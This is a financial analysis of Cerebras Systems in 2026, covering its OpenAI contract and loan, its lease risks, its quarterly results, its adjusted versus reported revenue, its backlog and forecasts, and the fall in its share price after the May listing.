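Komin said Cerebras needed far less capital per megawatt than most companies that rent out AI computing. It doesn't pay another chipmaker's profit margin, and OpenAI reimburses a significant part of what it spends on building data centres. Both reasons are sound, though the first weakens if Cerebras buys AMD racks for its own cloud, as it plans to.

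The larger risk is that Cerebras leases buildings and then has no customer for them. The lease liabilities on its balance sheet rose from $262 million to $569 million in the first half of 2026, and it was still adding sites. If OpenAI cancels a tranche, Cerebras still has to pay the rent. It could offer the space to other customers, but few need tens of megawatts.

The OpenAI loan could also put pressure on Cerebras's cash sooner than its repayment schedule suggests. At the end of June, Cerebras classed $736 million of the $918 million balance as current, meaning that it expected to settle that amount, or that OpenAI could demand it, within a year. If the loan were repaid in equal instalments over three years, only about a third of the balance would be due in that time. Cerebras may expect to repay early by supplying capacity, or its accountants may have allowed for OpenAI's right to demand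 repayment in some circumstances. Repaying $736 million in cash would hurt Cerebras but not endanger it, because it has $8.6 billion.

Cerebras would almost certainly need outside money if OpenAI took up its option on another 1.25 gigawatts. The parts would cost a further $12.5 billion to $13.5 billion at CS-4 prices. Selling shares has become an expensive way to raise that money. To raise $1 billion, Cerebras would have to sell 9.5 million shares at the 4 December closing price of $105.36, compared with 5.4 million at the offering price of $185.

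### Whether OpenAI can pay

The Wall Street Journal reported on 3 December that OpenAI's revenue was running nearly 20% below its target for the fourth quarter. Prior's article relayed the report and put OpenAI's revenue at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, roughly the same as in September. Cerebras's shares fell almost 18% the next day.

At that level of revenue, OpenAI can afford to pay Cerebras if it has few other large bills. The first 250 megawatts will cost it roughly $1.7 billion to $2.2 billion a year, or 3% to 4% of its revenue. All 750 megawatts would cost $5 billion to $6.7 billion a year, or 10% to 13%, plus the data centre costs it reimburses.

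But OpenAI has promised far more to other suppliers. The $600 billion of cloud contracts it had signed by January equal 12 years of its revenue at the current rate. Earlier in 2026, S&P estimated that OpenAI accounted for about half of Oracle's backlog, which has since grown to $664 billion. If the proportion has not changed, OpenAI has committed to pay Oracle about $330 billion, or more than six years of revenue at the current rate. Oracle's shares fell by more than 9% on the same day that Cerebras's fell.

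OpenAI does not have to pay these sums at once, and its revenue is now running at nearly four times its 2025 rate. Three flat months and a missed internal target do not mean it can't pay. But Sam Altman was counting on growth to cover the contracts. If OpenAI expected revenue of about $62 billion a year by now, as the reported shortfall implies, it is $12 billion a year below plan, and its obligations are still rising. It would have to raise the difference from investors or spend less.

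If OpenAI had to economise, it would probably start with capacity that it has not firmly ordered, including the 1.25 gigawatts from Cerebras. It could then cancel Cerebras's late tranches without breaking the contract. Capacity delivered on time would be harder to cancel, and OpenAI can also resell it to coding customers at a premium.

Cerebras has some protection if OpenAI stops paying. It would still hold the money OpenAI lent it, because OpenAI's own serious breach would not entitle OpenAI to demand early repayment. The loan equals about six months of fees on the first 250 megawatts, which would give Cerebras some time to find other customers but would not replace the contract.

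## Revenue, backlog and share price

Cerebras took in $584 million of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, more than the $510 million it reported for the whole of 2025. Revenue grew on both the standard measure and the one Cerebras prefers, but faster on the latter. Investors who bought shares at the May offering price of $185 had nonetheless lost 43% of their money by 4 December, when the shares closed at $105.36. The shares had started at a price that valued the company at more than 150 times its yearly revenue.

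### Results by quarter

All of the growth came from the cloud business, which includes OpenAI's payments. Cloud revenue rose from $102 million in the first nine months of 2025 to $351 million in the same period of 2026, while hardware revenue fell from $237 million to $234 million. The table's figures for the first two quarters come from the releases that Cerebras published in June and August, and most of those for the third come from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026). All figures except the margins are in millions of dollars.

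| | First quarter 2026 | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 110.6 | 54.1 | 68.9 |
| Cloud and other services | 82.8 | 126.0 | 141.9 |
| Reported revenue | 193.4 | 180.1 | 210.8 |
| Less costs passed through to customers | −4.1 | −14.5 | −16.4 |
| Plus cost of customer warrants | +2.1 | +44.3 | +36.4 |
| Core revenue | 191.3 | 209.9 | 230.9 |
| Gross margin, standard accounting | 45% | 14% | 20% |
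| Net result, standard accounting | −14.0 | −450.5 | About −160 |
| Net result, adjusted | −2.5 | −6.9 | +29.8 |

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of making the machines and running the service. It fell sharply in the second quarter, partly because Cerebras deducted $44.3 million of warrant costs from revenue. The cost of providing cloud services also rose, from $42.3 million in the first quarter to $101.4 million in the second, and grew by more than the revenue did. Some of the increase came from share-based pay for staff and data centre costs that customers reimburse. Excluding those items and the warrants, the cloud margin still fell from 53% to 42% in three months, as Cerebras rented back machines it had sold.

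Most of the $450.5 million loss in the second quarter came from $377 million of share awards to staff, compared with $9.6 million the quarter before. Companies often promise employees shares that become theirs only after a listing, and must then record several years' cost at once. That probably explains most of the jump, but some of the expense will continue. Share awards still cost $155.1 million in the third quarter, or 74% of reported revenue.

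These awards used some cash, although Cerebras leaves them out of its adjusted results on the grounds that they don't. In the second quarter, it paid about $416 million in tax on shares that staff received, mostly in connection with the offering. Companies usually do this by keeping some of an employee's shares and paying the tax authorities in cash.

#### The 2025 profit

Cerebras reported a net profit of $237.8 million for 2025, which came from a one-off gain rather than from customers. The gain, $363.3 million, was recorded in the second quarter, when a forward contract ended. In such a contract, a company promises to sell shares later on terms fixed in advance. If the shares become more valuable, the promise becomes more expensive to keep, and the company has to record the expected cost as a liability. When the contract ended, Cerebras removed the liability from its accounts and recorded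 the same amount as income, although it received no money.

The contract was almost certainly the one with G42, which had until April 2025 to buy $335 million of shares. Without the gain, Cerebras would have lost about $125 million that year.

A paper gain inflated Cerebras's net result for 2025 and the listing depressed its result for 2026, so comparing the two is not useful. Its adjusted loss fell from $55.3 million in the first half of 2025 to $9.4 million in the first half of 2026.

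### What core revenue measures

Cerebras calculates core revenue by adjusting its reported revenue, which was $210.8 million in the third quarter of 2026. It subtracted $16.4 million of data centre costs that customers had reimbursed and added back $36.4 million for the shares it was giving customers through warrants. Core revenue for the quarter was therefore about $231 million.

The first change is sensible because Cerebras earns almost nothing on reimbursed rent and power, and including them would overstate demand for its chips. The second change makes the company's results look better by leaving out the cost of warrants, which work as a discount on customers' orders and are treated as one in the standard accounts. Cerebras argues that this cost is a non-cash item unrelated to its prices.

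The choice makes a big difference to the growth rate. Neither adjustment applied a year earlier, when revenue was $135.7 million, so three growth rates are possible for the same quarter:

| Measure | Third quarter of 2026 | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Core revenue | $230.9 million | 70% |
| Reported revenue | $210.8 million | 55% |
| Reported revenue less reimbursed costs | $194.4 million | 43% |

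The last row is the best measure of what customers pay for the computing itself. That revenue grew 43%, which is still fast but well below the 110% growth of Nvidia's much larger data centre business.

The warrants also distort the hardware figures. In August, Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras shares plunge nearly 20% after missing earnings expectations* reported that hardware revenue had fallen 23% from a year earlier. But Cerebras had deducted $28 million of warrant costs from that revenue. Before the deduction, hardware revenue had risen 17%, from $70.3 million to $82.1 million. In the third quarter, hardware revenue fell on both measures, by 29% as reported and by about 11% before warrant costs.

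This gap between core and reported revenue will last for years. At the end of June, Cerebras had $1.13 billion of customer warrants on its balance sheet that it had yet to deduct from revenue, up from $152 million six months earlier.

### A loss of 67 cents or a profit of 12

Several accounts of the third-quarter results, published on 12 November, compared figures that aren't comparable. Cerebras lost 67 cents a share under standard accounting but made a profit of 12 cents a share on its adjusted figures. Wheatley described the 67 cents as a loss before costs such as stock compensation, when it is the loss after them, though he warned that it was not directly comparable with the 14-cent loss analysts had expected. 24/7 Wall St. labelled the figure correctly but compared it with the same forecast and called the result a big miss.

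The analysts were almost certainly forecasting the adjusted result. Their expected loss of 14 cents a share comes to about $34 million on roughly 240 million shares, and share awards alone cost Cerebras more than four times that. Their forecast should therefore be compared with the adjusted profit of 12 cents a share.

Reports also disagreed on whether revenue beat expectations. Analysts had expected $214.7 million, which 24/7 Wall St. compared with reported revenue and judged a narrow miss, while Wheatley compared it with core revenue and judged a comfortable beat. Wheatley was right, because Cerebras had told analysts in August to expect core revenue of $214 million to $216 million. Yicai's *Cerebras Systems第三财季核心营收为2.309亿美元 高于预估* (2026), a news flash from a Chinese financial service, called the 20% gross margin far below the 35.7% that analysts expected, but this comparison probably also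 mixes two measures, because Cerebras had forecast 38% to 40% on its adjusted measure.

The adjusted profit of $29.8 million, which Securities Times called a return to profit, also deserves some scepticism because it depended on about $62 million of other income. Cerebras still lost about $32 million on chips and computing, an adjusted operating margin of −14%, though it had forecast −24%. Most of the other income was presumably interest on the money from the share offering, since 4% a year on $8 billion would bring in $80 million a quarter before the cost of OpenAI's loan.

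### The backlog and the forecasts

Cerebras had a backlog of $24.6 billion at the end of 2025, $25.4 billion at the end of June 2026 and $26.1 billion at the end of September. It recognised $584 million of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Even if all of that revenue came out of the backlog, new contracts added only about $2.1 billion, a tenth of the value of OpenAI's order.

Cerebras expected to record only about 15% of the year-end backlog, or $3.7 billion, as revenue in 2026 and 2027, 43% in 2028 and 2029, and the rest later. This schedule depends on Cerebras delivering on time, but its first tranches for OpenAI are late.

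The company's forecasts fit the backlog closely. Cerebras raised its forecast of core revenue for 2026 twice, from $855–865 million in June to $880–890 million in August and $940–960 million in November. Andrew Feldman expects revenue to triple in 2027, which would bring it to about $2.85 billion. Core revenue for the two years would total about $3.8 billion, compared with $3.7 billion from the backlog. The comparison is rough because the backlog includes some of the reimbursed costs that core revenue leaves out.

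By the end of 2025, Cerebras had therefore signed most of the work it needs for 2027, so the forecast doesn't depend on finding a large new customer. The forecast also leaves little room for revenue from Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft. Cerebras either expects these companies to spend modestly at first or is counting on them to offset any delays in capacity for OpenAI.

#### The fourth quarter

Cerebras forecast core revenue of $310 million to $330 million for the fourth quarter, far above the market estimate of $271.2 million reported by Yicai. Revenue would rise almost 40% in three months. Komin expected cloud revenue to stay flat, so the growth would have to come from the rest of the business.

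According to Yicai, core hardware revenue was $86 million in the third quarter, which leaves about $145 million for the cloud. If cloud revenue stays at that level, Cerebras has to sell $165 million to $185 million of hardware in the fourth quarter, roughly twice as much as in the third. This is plausible, since Komin had mentioned several large hardware deals in August. But Cerebras will then be moving back toward one-off hardware sales, whereas 24/7 Wall St. described the shift from those sales to recurring cloud contracts as defining the company.

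A few big hardware deliveries could also raise Cerebras's revenue in 2026 without raising it in 2027, because each machine brings in most of its revenue once, while a cloud contract brings in revenue for years.

#### What tripling would take

If Cerebras kept selling about $175 million of hardware a quarter throughout 2027, hardware would bring in $700 million and the cloud business would have to bring in the other $2.15 billion. At OpenAI's price of $6.7 million to $8.9 million per megawatt per year, Cerebras would need to be paid for an average of 240 to 320 megawatts over the year. It was probably supplying OpenAI with 32 to 43 megawatts in the third quarter of 2026.

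Cerebras's smaller cloud customers probably pay more per megawatt than OpenAI does, because they don't buy in bulk, so the company could manage with somewhat less. By November it had also secured 700 megawatts of data centre capacity for delivery by the end of 2027, 100 more than in August. But capacity that opens in December 2027 adds almost nothing to that year's revenue. To triple its revenue, Cerebras needs most of the growth to come early in the year, and it has already warned of delays in parts of 2027.

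Analysts have mostly accepted the forecast. Prior put their average estimate for 2027 at about $3 billion, slightly more than Cerebras's own figure.

### From $8 billion to $95 billion and back

Cerebras raised $1.1 billion from private investors in September 2025 at a valuation of $8.1 billion, and another $1.0 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $23 billion. The OpenAI order came between the two rounds and no doubt explains much of the increase in valuation.

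In May, Cerebras sold shares to the public at $185 and raised $6.4 billion before fees, which it called the largest share offering ever by a chip company. The shares began trading on 14 May and reached $386.34 that day. At the close, Cerebras was worth about $95 billion.

Press reports of the company's value vary partly because they use different share counts. Cerebras had about 223 million shares in issue after the offering, but at that count a $95 billion valuation would mean $426 a share, more than anyone paid. The valuation must also include warrants, options and staff awards, which bring the total to roughly 305 million shares and imply a first closing price of about $311. The table uses this larger count from May onwards and compares each valuation with reported revenue for the latest four completed quarters.

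| Date | Price per share | Value of Cerebras | Revenue over four quarters | Value as a multiple of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025, private round | $36.23 | $8.1 billion | $356 million | 23 |
| February 2026, private round | $89.02 | $23 billion | $510 million | 45 |
| May 2026, offering price | $185 | $56 billion | $604 million | 93 |
| 14 May 2026, first close | About $311 | $95 billion | $604 million | 157 |
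| 12 November 2026 | $97.75 | $30 billion | $756 million | 39 |
| 4 December 2026 | $105.36 | $32 billion | $756 million | 42 |

On this measure, the fall in the share price has brought Cerebras back to about where private investors valued it in February. The December price is still 18% above what those investors paid. Buyers in the public offering have borne most of the loss. Cerebras kept the proceeds from selling them about 34.6 million shares, which were worth roughly $2.8 billion less in December than in May.

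Cerebras had $8.6 billion in cash at the end of June, equal to more than a quarter of the December value, but it has since been spending that money on machines and data centres.

A multiple of past revenue makes any fast-growing company look expensive. Prior put the shares at roughly 12 times expected sales after the December fall, compared with an average of 32 times since the listing. If Cerebras does triple its revenue in 2027, the shares are much less expensive than they look at 42 times sales. The price depends mostly on whether investors believe the forecast, and they have changed their minds about it several times.

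### Why the shares fell

The price had dropped below $185 by October. Four explanations are common, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The main evidence that margins affect Cerebras's share price comes from 23 June, when the company published its first results since going public. Its shares sank, as Wheatley reported in *Shares of AI chipmaker Cerebras sink following first earnings report* (2026). Revenue had nearly doubled, but Cerebras forecast that its adjusted gross margin would fall from 47% to between 36% and 38% in the next quarter. Dina put the drop in the shares at 10% and attributed it to the squeeze on margins.

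Cerebras shares fell by nearly 20% in August after the second-quarter results. Tom's Hardware said the results had missed expectations, while SiliconANGLE's *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems' stock plunges, despite posting solid earnings and guidance* (2026) described them as solid. Cerebras had beaten its own forecasts for revenue and margins and raised its outlook for the year. But it forecast that in the following quarter core revenue would grow by only about 2% and its adjusted operating loss would widen from 16% of revenue to about 24%. With the shares priced so high, the prospect of a quarter with almost no growth may have been enough to make investors sell.

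These two falls account for less than half of the decline. Drops of 10% and 20% alone would have taken a $311 share to about $224. Most of the remaining decline came on days when Cerebras published no results.

Some of it may have come from lockup expiries. When a company lists, its staff and earlier investors usually promise not to sell their shares for a set period. Cerebras sold only about 15% of its shares in May, so the number available to trade could multiply as these promises expired. Lockups commonly last up to 180 days, which for Cerebras would have ended around 10 November. Two days later the shares stood at $97.75, a price at which the many holders who had bought at $36 or less could take a large profit. Without figures for who sold, the timing is only weak evidence that lockup expiries played a part.

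Investors also had reason to doubt how much OpenAI needed Cerebras's chips. The shares fell at the end of September, when SemiAnalysis said that OpenAI was running its newest fast mode on Nvidia GPUs. The news probably hurt the shares more than the loss of one product would justify, because it raised the possibility that OpenAI would not use its option on another 1.25 gigawatts. However, the shares were already well below their May level.

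Chip shares then sold off during October and November, and Cerebras would probably have fallen even without bad news of its own. Its share price after the third-quarter results supports this. The shares rose about 18% in late trading on 12 November, which would have taken them to around $115, but they were back below $100 by the end of the month. Cerebras had also disclosed its late deliveries to OpenAI on 12 November, so the sell-off may not have been the only reason the gain disappeared.

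#### The first week of December

Two pieces of news in early December moved Cerebras's shares abruptly. One was Nvidia's announcement on 1 December of a multi-year partnership with Cerebras. Cerebras had closed the previous day at about $99.60, 46% below its offering price. Inquisitr's *Cerebras shares jump more than 19% on multiyear AI inference deal* (2026) collected reports of gains between 19% and 27%, which differ mainly because the price moved during the day. Nvidia's own shares rose by about 3%.

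By 3 December the shares had reached about $128. They then fell almost 18% in a day on news that OpenAI was missing its revenue target, erasing about four-fifths of the gain from the partnership.

Investors evidently treat Cerebras's shares as partly a bet on OpenAI. That is reasonable, since OpenAI accounts for most of the backlog and the 2027 forecasts depend on it.

### Price targets

Prior found 11 analysts with a mean price target of $210.18, almost exactly twice the closing price on 4 December. Analysts usually set such targets for about a year ahead. At the target price, Cerebras would be worth about $64 billion, or 21 times the $3 billion of revenue that analysts expect for 2027. To reach that price, Cerebras would have to meet its forecast and persuade investors to pay nearly twice as much for each dollar of expected sales as they did in December.

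The average may also be out of date. Analysts rarely revise their targets within a day, so most of the 11 had probably set theirs before the news about OpenAI's revenue. Cerebras reports its fourth-quarter results early in 2027, but Oracle's results on 14 December should indicate sooner whether OpenAI is keeping to its spending plans.
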